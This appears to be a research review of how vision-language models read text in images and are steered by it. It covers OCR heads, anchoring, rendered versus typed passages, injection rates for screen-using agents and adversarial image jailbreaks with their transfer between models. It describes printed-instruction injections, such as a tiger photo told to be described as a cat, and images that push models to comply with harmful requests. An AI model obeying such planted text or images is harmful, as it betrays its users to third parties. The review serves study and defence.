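Masking OCR heads hurt reading from images and hardly affected reading from typed text. In Qwen2-VL-7B, masking retrieval heads mainly hurt reading from typed text, although it also lowered the score on documents by 9 points. In InternVL2-8B, masking retrieval heads made no difference on these two tests but lowered the score on a second typed-text test, HotpotQA, from 35.8 to 25.7.

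The heads also respond to the shapes of characters. When Baek and colleagues used single characters as passkeys, "1" and "i" shared four of their five highest-scoring heads, and "9", "g" and "q" shared three. Similar shapes probably produce similar visual tokens, which draw attention from the same heads.

Steinberg and Gal cite this study as finding OCR heads at 50% to 60% depth, in line with their own result for Qwen3-VL-4B. Baek and colleagues do not give that figure, and the heads they name for these characters are in layers 2, 3, 14, 17 and 19 of a 28-layer model. Steinberg and Gal also ablated the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to text than to background, most of them in layers 17 to 24. Reading performance fell by 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 when they ablated random heads. Projecting out directions in the same region lowered it by roughly 70 points, so either other heads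 also carry text or the projection damages more than the transport of text.

### Are these heads a separate class?

The case for treating OCR heads as a separate class rests partly on measuring their overlap with retrieval heads. Baek and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. They found a similarity of 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B, and concluded that the two kinds are clearly distinct.

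The similarity of 0.347 looks low partly because the two sets differ in size. Baek and colleagues found that, on average, about 91% more heads were active for text in images than for typed text. If a model had 100 retrieval heads and 191 OCR heads, a similarity of 0.347 would mean that 75 heads were in both sets, which is three quarters of the retrieval heads. Consistent with this, on questions about book covers, the ten strongest retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-7B also had an average OCR score of 0.29, while the ten strongest OCR heads had an average retrieval score of only 0.01. This suggests that retrieval heads copy from both typed text and images, and that some additional heads work only on images.

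Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues reported much stronger overlap in *From Retrieval to Recognition* (September 2026). They asked models to transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and credited a head only when its strongest attention fell on the image patches for the token the model was writing. They separately identified the heads that copy from typed text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, which has 336 heads, the top 20 of each kind shared 13 heads for passages, 17 for tables and 15 for formulas. Two random sets of 20 would share about one. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlaps were 15, 15 and 13.

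Ablation showed that the heads in Qwen2-VL-2B help both to copy typed text and to read text from images. Removing the 20 strongest text-copying heads raised the error rate in transcribing passages from 0.11 to 0.62, where 0 is a perfect transcription. Removing the 20 strongest OCR heads lowered recall of typed text from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40, depending on the material used to find them. The link was weaker in Qwen3-VL-2B, where removing the top 20 OCR heads left recall of typed text unchanged. When Huangfu and colleagues removed 27, recall fell to 0.41 for heads found with tables and 0.34 for those found with formulas, but only to 0.97 for those found with ordinary passages.

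They also tested what the shared heads transmit. They took two images that differed in one character, such as "Score = 3" and "Score = 8", and recorded the model's attention as it was about to write the digit for the first image. They kept that attention fixed in the shared heads and replaced only the values at the digit's patches with those from the second image. For passages, this moved the model's preference towards the second character by an average of 4.5 in log-probability units, compared with 0.7 for random heads in the same layers. Replacing values elsewhere in the image had no effect. So these heads carry the identity of the character at the place they attend to, but they aren't sufficient alone, since the model still preferred the original character.

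These results are evidence against a wholly separate reading system, at least in small Qwen models, though Huangfu and colleagues call the match "substantial but incomplete". Some of the disagreement with the 2025 study may come from the task, because transcribing a page involves constant copying, whereas finding a passkey involves a search followed by a few copied tokens. Model size may matter too, as the earlier study used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The best remaining evidence for a separate class comes from InternVL2-8B, which the newer study did not include. In that model, overlap was lowest and masking retrieval heads did not affect document reading.

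In a second revision the same month, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) found in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* that heads responsible for reading also put other image content into words. They placed random English words on photographs and asked four models, including Qwen3-VL-2B and 8B, to transcribe them. They then used the logit lens to convert each head's output, at the position where the model was about to write, directly into probabilities over the vocabulary. A head scored highly if its output favoured the printed word. Ablating the top 10% of heads abolished reading in all four models, while ablating as many random heads from late layers did less damage.

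They then forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to other parts of a picture. When the heads attended to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers", and when they attended to a branch, it wrote "branch". Without any interference, two such heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to a subtitle when the prompt asked for a transcription and to a cartoon mouse when it asked which animal was in the picture.

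Huangfu and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Ablating the heads shared by reading and copying barely affected Qwen2-VL-2B's performance on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. But a model can answer such a question without naming the object, and these heads may specifically produce a word for what is in a patch. If so, copying a typed word, transcribing a printed one and naming a bird's wing are versions of one operation, and some heads are more active in one version than in another.

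### When the answer draws on the visual tokens

Most of the heads that Feucht and colleagues identified are in late layers. The scoring method somewhat favours late heads, because the logit lens works best close to the output. Huangfu and colleagues scored heads by attention instead and still found OCR heads past the middle of Qwen2-VL-2B, at around layer 17 to 19 of 28 on average (62% to 67% depth).

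Research on objects has found similar results. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA-1.5, an open model whose visual tokens all enter at the first layer. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of 576 tokens, with an average vector, the model failed on 87% of the questions about the object that it had previously answered correctly. Blocking attention at different layers indicated that the final position extracts the object's identity from those tokens in the middle to late layers. According to a summary in Rostami's *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), Kaduri and colleagues also found in *What's in the Image?* (2024) that models use image tokens selectively and mainly in the middle to late layers. *How Multimodal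 LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) uses probes to give a broader account, in which early layers link the question to the image, middle layers reason and late layers form the answer.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, tested reading directly, using pairs of images with different words on a blank background. While Qwen2.5-VL-7B was writing its answer to one image, they replaced the visual tokens at a single layer with those from the other image. Doing this at layer 22 of 28 (79% depth) changed the output for 92.8% of pairs, while most other layers had little effect. The effect peaked at layer 12 for counting objects and at layer 18 for locating them. Shi and colleagues call such narrow groups of layers vision function layers, and reading was the deepest function they tested. However, they counted any change in the output, so a garbled word would count as much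 as the word from the other image.

A second experiment, by Shi and colleagues, avoids that problem by measuring accuracy after deleting all visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, scored 82.2 on OCRBench when intact, 76.3 without visual tokens in its last 4 layers, and 5.5 without them in its last 8. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, scored 33.0 when intact, 31.7 without visual tokens in its last 8 layers, and 10.1 without them in its last 16. So reading depended heavily on visual tokens about 71% to 86% of the way through the Qwen model and 50% to 75% of the way through LLaVA.

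Both of these models receive all visual tokens at the first layer, so by Steinberg and Gal's account they should resolve text early. *VisiPruner* (2025) gives further evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B does not. The intact model scored 23.9 for reading. Removing visual information from layers 0 to 7 raised the score to 25.2, and removing it from layers 8 to 14 lowered the score only to 21.4.

The early peak in InternVL3.5 can still be a real effect. Projecting directions out of the visual tokens at layer 2 changes what those tokens contain at every later layer, so a head that fetches a word at layer 20 would fetch a damaged copy. Early removal can therefore ruin reading even if the model doesn't use the text until much later. The late removal at layers 19 to 22 would interrupt the fetching or the writing. In that case, Steinberg and Gal's experiment shows where text information is vulnerable to removal,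 while the experiments with swapped and deleted tokens better indicate when the model uses it to answer.

Other methods confirm that the words are available long before then. Krojer and colleagues, whose method could recover printed words from the visual tokens, also found that these tokens change very little as they pass through the layers. The logit lens is misleading for the same tokens. For a patch showing the word "couch", it returned "potato", apparently because it predicts what might come next instead of describing what is there. In earlier results, only about a third of visual tokens were interpretable in some larger models, such as LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these low figures to a few stored word vectors that were the nearest neighbour of most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. After they corrected for this, 50% to 80% of visual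 tokens were interpretable at all layers in the three models with the largest drops.

Feucht and colleagues reached the same conclusion using the reading heads themselves. For each head, two weight matrices determine what it outputs when it attends to a given token. They multiplied these together and summed the products over the top 10% of heads:

L = Σ W_O W_V

Applying L to a token's hidden state gives roughly what all of these heads would output if they attended to that token, and the logit lens turns the result into words. This method recovered "pathway" from an image patch containing the printed word PATHWAY, and it produced interpretable words from layer 0 onwards. The information also affects the model's behaviour. Feucht and colleagues used an approximate inverse of L to replace the "tractor" component with a "revolver" component in the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B, and the model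 described a surreal revolver modified to look like a full-sized classic car.

A printed word seems to be usable at the language model's first layer and to stay at its own position until attention heads in the second half of the model copy it from there. This leaves few layers to process the word afterwards, which some researchers suggest is one reason models fail to refuse harmful requests in images.

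The word may also reach the answer through the question's tokens. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen3-VL-4B on pairs of pictures with the same question and copied hidden states from one run to the other. When the model named an object, copying the question's hidden states made almost no difference, so the final position was taking the answer directly from the visual tokens. When the question was where one object was relative to another, the model's answers followed the question's hidden states in 91% of cases with natural photographs. The information had moved from the visual tokens to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and changing the visual tokens after that had no effect.

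Small changes could change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model also relied partly on the question's tokens to name an object. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model often kept its accuracy by using the question's tokens instead. They warn that blocking a route can show what a model can do rather than what it normally does.

Their tasks did not include reading. In the swapping experiment by Shi and colleagues, the model had already processed the question with the original image, so the change in its output must have come from the answer tokens attending directly to the visual tokens. Copying a single word thus appears to use the direct route. Answering a question that requires more than copying, such as which of two signs shows the lower price, might also use the question's tokens, but only if the question comes after the image.

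## When does a model obey text in an image rather than just read it?

A model can transcribe a printed instruction correctly and still not act on it. Zhu (2025) demonstrated this in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* by asking models what a photograph of a tiger showed. One copy of the photograph had no text, another had a line telling the model to say hello instead of describing the picture, and a third had a line telling it to answer as if the tiger were a cat. Zhu also asked each model what text was on the image, which tests reading alone. In the table, B stands for billions of parameters.

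| Models | Transcribed the text | Said hello | Answered as if there were a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (3B), Qwen-VL (7B), MiniGPT (13B), Llava (8B, 13B and 32B) | Yes | No | No |
| Llava (72B), Qwen-VL-Max | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhu concludes that whether a model obeys depends on its size, because larger models are better at following instructions in general. The Llava models fit this, since only the largest obeyed. But the evidence comes from one photograph, and models from different companies differ in training as well as size.

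In a larger test, Zhu asked Llava-72B to pick the breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs from four options. It chose correctly 91.0% of the time. Zhu then added faint text telling the model to name a particular wrong breed. The model named that breed in up to 37.6% of photographs when the text was hardest to see, and in up to 76.6% when it was easier to see. With the easier-to-see text, nearly all of the model's mistakes were the breed it was told to name. Zhu did not test photographs that carried only the breed's name, so these results don't establish that the model was obeying the command. Vision encoders already confuse a printed name with the object it names, so the command may have added little.

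The models in Zhu's study date from 2023 and 2024, and size is now a poor guide to whether a model will obey text in an image. Some newer models of 4 to 8 billion parameters respond strongly to printed text. Developers also train their largest models to ignore instructions from third parties, so a highly capable model may now be less likely than a small one to obey a printed instruction.

### How a printed number shifts a rating

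People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Don't Look at the Numbers* tests for the same effect in six vision-language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The typed prompt asked each model to rate how appealing a street scene looked, from 0 to 10. The 700 scenes came from 14 cities, and each appeared with a printed line asking for a rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

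The printed number shifted every model's ratings. It accounted for 18% of the variation in Gemma-4-E4B's ratings and 77% in Qwen3-VL-8B's. When answering without reasoning first, Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly the printed number for every scene marked 2, 4, 6 or 8. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect in the models tested with it. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the printed numbers changed ratings by 2.09 points on average, more than the 0.85 points from blurring and compressing the images.

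A comparison of four wordings on three of the models suggests that they weren't simply obeying the line's request for a particular rating. A plain label giving a score had the strongest effect, stronger than the request. The models also don't seem to have treated the number as another viewer's opinion, because a line attributing the rating to another person generally had the weakest effect.

A simpler explanation is that the model copies the number, much as it copies a word when transcribing, because the number's label matches the field it has to fill. The typed prompt asked for a field named "score", and the most effective label used the same word. This would explain both the exact copying and the ranking of the wordings, but the study doesn't test it.

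The paper also reports results from linear probes on the hidden states of five of the models. One set of probes had to identify which of the six numbers was printed on the image, and a second set had to predict the rating the model gave the same scene when no number was printed on it.

| Model | Printed number decodable with roughly 95% accuracy or better | Number probe levels off | Rating of the clean picture best predicted |
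|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Layer 12 | Layer 34 | Layer 34 |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, these layers are at 19%, 39% and 58% depth. The paper concludes that in all five models the number becomes fully readable before the judgement of the picture is complete, but its own results for Gemma-3 show layer 34 for both. The layer where a probe levels off is also a fragile measure. Gemma-3's number probe was already 98.3% accurate at layer 12, so layer 34 marks only the last small improvement.

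The comparison of images with different numbers showed that the number caused the ratings to move. Inside the models, the study used only probes, so these results do not show at which layers the number changes the output. The number might be available at layer 7 but have no effect until attention heads past the middle of the model copy it, as they do in transcription. Activation patching between copies of a scene marked 8 and 2, one layer at a time, could show where the number takes effect.

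The paper also measures how similar the hidden states are with and without the printed line. In Qwen3-VL-4B, cosine similarity fell from 0.87 at layer 6 to 0.10 at layer 7, where the number became decodable, and recovered to 0.85 by layer 35. In Gemma-3, similarity was 0.999 at layer 15, even though the number was already decodable. Information about the number can therefore occupy a very small part of the hidden state, and a large change at one layer is weak evidence that the model starts using the number there.

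### Does a model believe a typed statement or a rendered one?

Text in an image can also influence an answer without giving a command, by stating something false. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) compared how readily 13 models change their answers to match a contradictory passage when it is typed and when it is shown as an image. They first asked each model factual questions five times each, with no accompanying passage, and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. Then they gave the model a passage supporting a different answer, either as typed text or as black text on a white image.

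A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts. Lee and colleagues summarise the difference between the two forms as

G = 100 × (F_rendered − F_typed) ÷ (F_rendered + F_typed)

where F is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage. A positive G means that the model follows the rendered passage more often.

Nine of the 13 models favored the rendered passage on each of two question collections, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap. Readers can calculate the rates below from G and the absolute differences that Lee and colleagues report.

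| Model | ConflictQA, typed | ConflictQA, rendered | NQ-Swap, typed | NQ-Swap, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 41% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82% | 89% | 68% | 73% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 93% | 77% | 57% | 28% |

Most of the gaps in favour of rendered text were small, with six of the nine on ConflictQA below 7 percentage points. Many open models followed the passage in more than 80% of cases whether it was typed or rendered, which left little room for a difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a large gap because it usually rejected the typed passage but accepted the rendered one much more often. Perhaps its training to resist false typed statements carries over only partly to images, but the experiment doesn't test this.

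Earlier studies generally found that models trust text over images. Lee and colleagues point out that most studies of conflicts between sources used natural images, such as scenes and faces, so the model had to compare a sentence with a picture. When a passage is rendered as an image, the text and image versions contain the same sentences.

The preference was much less stable when a model received two passages, one typed and one rendered, that supported different wrong answers. On ConflictQA, seven of the ten open models favoured whichever passage came last. InternVL3-8B had a G of −93 when the typed passage came last and +59 when the rendered one did. The question followed both passages, so the attention mask allowed it to attend to both. The LLaVA models favoured the typed passage in both orders, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the rendered one in both.

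Part of the preference arises before the vision encoder runs. When Lee and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5-VL's images in LLaVA's way, with one small overview and several small crops, its G on NQ-Swap fell from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. Preparing LLaVA's images in Qwen's way raised LLaVA's G only from −35 to −31. Qwen2.5-VL's drop might just mean that it read the passage less accurately from small crops, in which case G would not measure trust at all.

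Prominence also matters. When the typed and rendered passages competed, colouring all of the text or the whole background had little effect, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger one. In a separate test, the researchers placed one useful passage among nine irrelevant typed ones. Models tended to answer better when the useful passage was an image, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 6.6 points when that passage was in the middle. This gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats images as more reliable, because the only image in a long text is conspicuous.

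Lee and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by instructing models to consider both sources. This reduced the imbalance in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but increased it in GPT-5.4, where G rose from +2 to +71 when the typed passage came last. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on conflicting evidence worked better. It reduced G from +74 to +52 when the rendered passage came last, but barely helped in the other order.

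### Words that people can read and models miss

The faint text in Zhu's photographs was hard for people to notice but legible to the model, and the reverse can also happen. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which one phrase, drawn in thin outlines, overlaps a second phrase formed by soft shading. They asked ten people and six commercial models from the GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude families to transcribe the text.

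At a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels, people read both phrases in 96.0% of images. The models read the outlined phrase in 80% to 100% of images but the shaded one in at most 1%. Telling the models that there were two phrases, and how to look for the second, did not help. Some then produced a second phrase, but it was usually unrelated to the one in the image.

When İncidelen and colleagues reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels, the thin outlines disappeared and neither people nor models could read the outlined phrase. But the models now read the shaded phrase in 94% to 100% of images. So they can read the shaded letters, and something about the sharp outlines stops them from doing so at the higher resolution. The researchers suggest that models may prioritize fine detail when fine and coarse patterns compete.

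The study tested only transcription, with one style of lettering. Even so, it shows that a model may not have read an instruction that its tester can read easily. Many systems also resize images before processing them, so a reviewer looking at the original may see different words from the ones the model receives.

### What developers want models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Instructions in the plain text of system, developer and user messages carry the sender's authority. Images, quoted text and tool outputs have "No Authority" by default, even inside a user's own message, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them authority.

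By this rule, a user who photographs a handwritten list of edits and asks the model to apply them has authorized it to follow the list, while a user who only asks for a summary has not. Answering as if the tiger were a cat is therefore a mistake. The small models in Zhu's test behaved correctly, though probably only because they couldn't follow the instruction.

The rule appears to have survived the latest revision in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the spec is reorganised around five values, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which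 emphasises character and virtue more.

A rule about authority determines how a model should treat commands, but much of the influence described above comes from statements, such as a label giving a score or a passage containing a false fact. Even if a model ignored every instruction in an image, the image's claims could still distort its answer. To avoid that, the model would have to judge whether the text is reliable and relevant to the question.

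### Injection rates for agents that use a screen

Whether a model obeys text in images matters most for agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. An agent may come across a web page containing instructions that neither the user nor the developer wrote, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Developers publish the success rates of such attacks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

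The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of an agent operating a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78% after eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests the model was easy to mislead in some situations and very hard to mislead in others. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded.

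Later models did far better, though on different tests. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to instructions placed directly in the conversation. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that attacks on an earlier model also succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through chat.

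None of these figures separates attacks through text that reaches the model as pixels from other attacks. A browser agent may receive a page's text as characters as well as a screenshot, and an attack could work through either. The Opus 4.6 result comes closest, since agents that operate graphical interfaces usually work from screenshots. The rates can also reflect safeguards outside the model, such as filters for injected instructions, so a rate of zero doesn't show that the model itself read a command in an image and ignored it.

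### Looking for the step inside the model

Very little mechanistic work isolates what makes a model go from reading text in an image to obeying it. In most studies of how models read such text, the task is to transcribe it or to give an answer printed in the image. These tasks require little more than reading the words correctly, so the experiments can identify the layers and heads through which a model reads a word, but not what makes the model treat it as an instruction.

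To study obedience separately from reading, researchers would need pairs of cases in which a model reads a printed line equally well but follows it in only one. They could use the same image with two typed requests, only one of which gives the printed line authority. Or they could compare a model before and after it is trained to ignore such lines. Activation patching between the two cases could then show where in the model they diverge. Comparing small and large models, as Zhu does, can't isolate obedience because such models differ in almost every way.

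The closest existing intervention tests statements rather than instructions. Lee and colleagues derived steering vectors from cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed either the typed or the rendered passage, then applied them to new questions. At the strongest setting, the rate at which the model followed the rendered passage fell from 42% to 30%, so changing the hidden states can shift which source the model follows. But when the typed passage came last, the intervention also greatly strengthened the model's existing preference for typed text, with G going from −39 to −87. The vectors seem to push the model towards typed text in general, and they might work partly by making the image harder for the model to read. Lee and colleagues say that a fuller mechanistic account has yet to be developed.

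Obeying must also involve more than the copying that attention heads do in transcription. If a scanned letter contains a line asking for a reply in French, the heads can copy the word "French" from the image, but the letter doesn't contain the French words of the reply, so the line has to change how the model chooses every word of the reply. This change could happen while the model processes the user's request, if the image comes first, or only once it begins to answer. The experiments on reading don't show which.

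## How do pixel changes without readable text steer a model?

An adversarial image without any words can influence a model much as a written instruction does. In *Image Hijacks*, an early demonstration, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised images so that LLaVA answered as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. The model not only repeated the false claim but also named the Tiber when they asked which river runs beside the tower.

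Typing the same claim into the prompt worked on all 20 test questions, and the most heavily altered picture worked on 85% of them. Pictures kept closer to the original worked less often, and those with the smallest changes never worked.

### Why pixels give finer control than words

An optimiser improves an input in small steps, guided by predictions of what each small change will do. This works well for images because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, and one calculation gives the effect of every pixel on the model's output. Typed text is harder to optimise because nothing in the vocabulary lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The search has to jump from one token to another, and the effect of a jump is hard to predict.

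Slight changes in brightness can also give visual tokens values that no word has, because visual tokens, unlike typed ones, aren't limited to the vectors in the language model's embedding table.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether text attacks fail because the search for them is weak. They used brute force to find short texts that made GPT-2, a small text model, produce an unlikely word, so each puzzle had a known solution. They then ran the best text optimisers of the time on these puzzles. The stronger one solved 11.1%, and only 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The text attacks were therefore failing because the search was weak, and their failure was little evidence that the models were robust. With images, the researchers made every vision-language model they tested produce toxic text in every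 trial.

Images have a larger advantage over optimised text when the output has to be exact. When Bailey and colleagues tried to make LLaVA answer every question with one particular sentence, images succeeded up to 100% of the time, against 13.5% for optimised text. When they tried to make it comply with harmful requests, where many different answers count as success, the figures were 92% and 82%. Qi and colleagues showed in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) that a single image could make a model follow harmful instructions that were not used to optimise the image.

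### Disturbing an answer is easier than directing it

An altered picture can change a model's answer without producing what the attacker wanted. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) scored these two outcomes separately for 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. Each pair had one answer to a clean picture and one to an altered copy. By a simple measure of text difference, 66.4% of the answers had changed. Only 0.756% contained anything related to the intended message, and two answers (0.030%) contained it word for word.

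The 66.4% is an average over models that responded very differently. BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, changed none of its answers, while each of the other models changed at least 99%. Liu and Lao suggest several reasons why BLIP-2 was unaffected, including the way it shrinks the picture and passes it through a narrow connecting network, but did not test them.

Bailey and colleagues had reached 100% on a model they attacked directly, so Liu and Lao's tiny rate of directed answers isn't a general limit on what pixels can do. Liu and Lao transferred the signal from one image to many ordinary photographs, and they acknowledge that this step erases part of the message. Their result is a good reason to distrust studies that count any changed answer as a success.

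The few directed answers came mostly from pictures that looked like screenshots or documents. The model may already tend to write out addresses or account details when given such a picture, so a weak signal could be enough to change which ones it writes.

### Early layers tolerate little change

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, investigated which layers an adversarial image depends on. (This is not the group that studied captions and CLIP.) They took an image that made LLaVA-1.5-7B comply with a harmful request, and blended its features with those of a natural image at one layer at a time:

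h_mixed = (1 − μ) h_adversarial + μ h_natural

With μ = 0.1, the mixture is 90% adversarial and 10% natural. At layer 11 of 32 (34% depth), the image kept its effect only if the mixture was more than 90% adversarial. At layer 31, it still worked when the mixture was 40% natural.

Lin and colleagues conclude that these images rely on early-layer features specific to one model. They also found that small random-looking changes to the pixels or to the model's weights stopped the images from working. As optimisation continued, the images came to depend more on fine detail and less on the coarse patterns that carry most of a photograph's meaning.

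The difference between layers is weaker evidence about where the image acts. By layer 31 the model has almost finished computing its next word, so a mixture that is 60% adversarial may still produce the same word. A disturbance at layer 11 passes through 20 more layers, each of which can enlarge it. If researchers blended two ordinary photographs, such as one of a cat and one of a dog, the model's answer might also switch sooner at layer 11 than at layer 31. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the early brittleness is specific to adversarial images.

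### Why an image that works on one model often fails on another

If an adversarial image depends on such exact features, it should stop working in a model that computes slightly different ones. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found this in a study of more than 40 open models. Their images, optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests, always worked on the model they were made for but had almost no effect on others, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no other models.

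The attack transferred only partially, and only between near-copies of a model. An image made for one model raised the harmfulness score of three others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original. All four models had started from identical components and differed only in extra training data. Training a model further on the same data also weakened the effect. Two more passes through the data lowered one image's score from 87.5% to about 40%, not far above the 30% for a model under no attack.

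*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a geometric explanation for why a change that affects one model can fail to affect another. Two models can compute the same answers while storing the information along different directions in their hidden states. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the first model's output equals the first number while the second model's output equals the second. Adding (1, 0) to both hidden states changes the first model's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

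In general, let w be the direction the first model reads its output from, δ the change to its hidden state, and Q the rotation that relates the two models. Then

effect on the first model = w · δ

effect on the second model = w · (Qδ)

These are equal only if the rotation leaves the relevant direction in place. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect of the first model's best possible change on the second model is, on average, about √(2/πH) times as strong as on the first, and it is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2% as strong. By contrast, a change to the shared input affects both models equally because they compute the same function of it.

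Gupta and colleagues argue that typed text is the shared input for vision-language models, while an image acts more like a direct change to the hidden states. In support, they found that optimised text can work on models it was not made for, with success rates from 0% to 100%. They also compared how models represented the same 100 pictures. No two models' representations were alike just after the projector, but by the final layer, those of models built on the same language model had become very similar. This suggests that models differ most at the projector.

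The theory is only a rough guide to real models, which are not rotated copies of one another, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Every model also receives the same pixels, so the argument works only if models respond similarly to ordinary pictures but differently to the strange patterns an optimiser finds.

Newer results cast some doubt on the claim that adversarial images don't transfer between models. Lin and colleagues made ordinary adversarial images on LLaVA-1.5-7B and tried up to 100 of them per harmful request on other models. At least one worked for 26% to 84% of requests on three open models, depending on the model and the collection of requests. The rates were 0% to 1% on GPT-5, 1% to 3% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4% to 16% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may have answered some of these requests even without the changes to the images, and the main results give no rate for unaltered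 pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues did compare each image with its starting version.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low rates on two other open models, one of them Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to a different architecture. But Qwen2.5-VL also has a separate vision encoder and projector, so better safety training seems at least as likely to be the cause.

In February 2026, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reported attacks that transferred to other models significantly better than earlier ones. In October, *Answer It or Not?* found that attacks were still substantially less successful on other models than on the one used to optimise them. That same month, however, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* gave examples of altered pictures that current GPT, Gemini and Claude models all misdescribed, such as a panda they called a dog.

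In 2023, Bailey and colleagues distinguished adversarial images that change what a model recognizes from those meant to work like an instruction. This distinction helps to reconcile these findings. Models trained on similar photographs learn similar features for dogs, so a pattern that resembles a dog to one encoder may resemble a dog to another. There is no comparable reason for the same meaningless pattern to work as "comply with the next request" in different models.

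In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), images meant only to spoil an answer transferred between models with related vision encoders, and sharing a language model made little difference. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, images meant to make a model comply did not transfer better when models shared an encoder. Spoiling an answer may require only damage to the encoder's output, whereas steering the model requires the projector to map that output to a quite specific part of the language model's input space.

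### When the image is corrupted and the answer is right

A model can also answer correctly after an adversarial image has altered its visual tokens. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) altered 200 photographs to push Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards describing a coconut. The model mentioned a coconut for only 38 of them, which the researchers classed as susceptible. They used the logit lens to see how highly "coconut" ranked among the 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary, and compared each altered photograph with its original.

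| Photographs | Change in rank at the projector's output | Change in rank at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 susceptible (encoder affected, coconut mentioned) | 5,724 places closer | 3,754 places closer |
| 9 with a gap (encoder affected, no coconut mentioned) | 2,274 places closer | 3,232 places closer |
| 50 of the 153 resistant (encoder less affected) | 3,619 places closer | 1,580 places further away |

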